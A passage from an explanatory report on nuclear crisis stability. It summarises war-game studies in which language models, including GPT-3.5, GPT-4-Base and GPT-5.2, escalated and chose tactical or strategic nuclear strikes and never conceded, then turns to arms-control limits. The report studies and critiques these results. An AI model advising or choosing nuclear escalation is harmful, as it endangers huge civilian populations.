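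The outcome is weak evidence of how China would react to losing half its mobile missiles to US forces. China has fewer weapons that would survive such an attack, and the attacker would be a nuclear power that could destroy the rest.

### War games with language models

Officers may turn to language models for advice in crises like these, so researchers have tested how such models behave in simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes games with eight imaginary countries, in which the same model controlled all eight. Over 14 turns, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

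They scored every action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. Average scores were higher at the end than at the start for every model and situation, but most of these increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 had the largest increase, from about 10 to 26 in the neutral situation.

Nuclear use was rare in most of the games. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose it. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5 chose it about 1.2 times per game and Llama 2 about 0.4 times, counting all eight countries. GPT-4-Base, which lacks the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose it about 20 times per game. This training evidently made a large difference, but companies don't normally offer models without it to the public.

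In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models in a two-player game between imaginary nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, each player announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. Some games had a deadline.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Share of its games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
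|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 was usually restrained when it had unlimited time but used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. This result bears most directly on the search for nuclear forces, because a leader who expects to lose launchers soon also faces a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the effect of time can't be fully separated from the effect of the scenario.

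The game also included accidents, which gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of becoming more severe than the player had chosen. Only that player was told it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached full strategic nuclear war twice because accidents escalated the lesser nuclear options it had chosen, while Gemini deliberately chose full strategic nuclear war once.

Payne's rules favour escalation. The player that chooses the more severe action normally gains territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead wins the game, so a player that makes a concession tends to lose territory. This makes the lack of concessions less surprising, and a game that took away points for destroyed cities might have produced different results. The rules don't explain everything, because GPT-5.2 held back under the same rules when it had no deadline.

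Neither experiment had people play the same game for comparison. Payne cites a 2024 study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, which suggests that the game's rules aren't the only cause of the models' aggression. But the results varied widely between models and depended on how the situation was worded, and the companies have since released newer models. The experiments are a good reason to test any model that gives crisis advice under time pressure. They don't show how likely a real adviser would be to recommend nuclear use, let alone how likely a leader would be to agree.

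### Limits on tracking, targeting and alert

Governments could agree to restrict the search, for example by keeping attack submarines away from the other side's missile submarines or drones away from its launcher bases. Each side could watch for large ships and aircraft in the forbidden areas, but small seabed sensors would be much harder to find.

Limits on software would be even harder to verify. The same satellites and detectors can track tanks, cargo ships and missile launchers. The Missouri network was trained on fewer than 100 real sites, so a country could train its software to find a new kind of target soon after an inspection. Inspectors would also need access to secret programs and target lists, which no nuclear power is likely to allow.

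An agreement between India and Pakistan is a partial precedent for rules on targeting. Every year since 1992, the two countries have exchanged lists of nuclear facilities that they promise not to attack. The lists cover sites such as reactors, but not missile units. Listing where mobile launchers hide would remove the secrecy that protects them, and a promise not to attack them would be hard to trust once a war began.

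The START treaty of 1991 gave the United States and the Soviet Union a way to count each other's mobile launchers without revealing where they were hidden. Either country could ask the other to display some of its launchers in the open, where satellites could photograph them. The launchers could then go back into hiding. A similar arrangement today would limit fears about the size of an arsenal, but the photographs would also give each side more examples for training its detectors.

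Changes in alert status are easier to see. Inspectors could check that a country stored its warheads away from its missiles. In a crisis, though, the country could put them back together, and its rival might then hurry to do the same. The Arms Control Association proposes that nuclear states move away from plans for prompt retaliation and discuss automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. A country can announce that it won't launch on warning, but others can't verify the order its officers would receive.

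Politics is another obstacle to nuclear talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that Chinese officials want to stabilise relations with the United States before discussing nuclear issues. CSIS suggests that China may also wait until its forces are closer to American ones in number and quality. Unofficial talks continue. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a US–Chinese group urging both governments to prepare for AI incidents, such as interference with a nuclear command network, that could leave leaders minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked.

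The most practical measures don't require an agreement. China could have separate teams assess its satellite and radar data before software combines the two. The United States could protect its bombers better on the ground and defend its silos with short-range interceptors. CSIS points out that these interceptors would be no use against Chinese missiles aimed at cities. Such steps make it less risky for a country to wait during an alarm, without giving its rival a new reason to fear for its own weapons.
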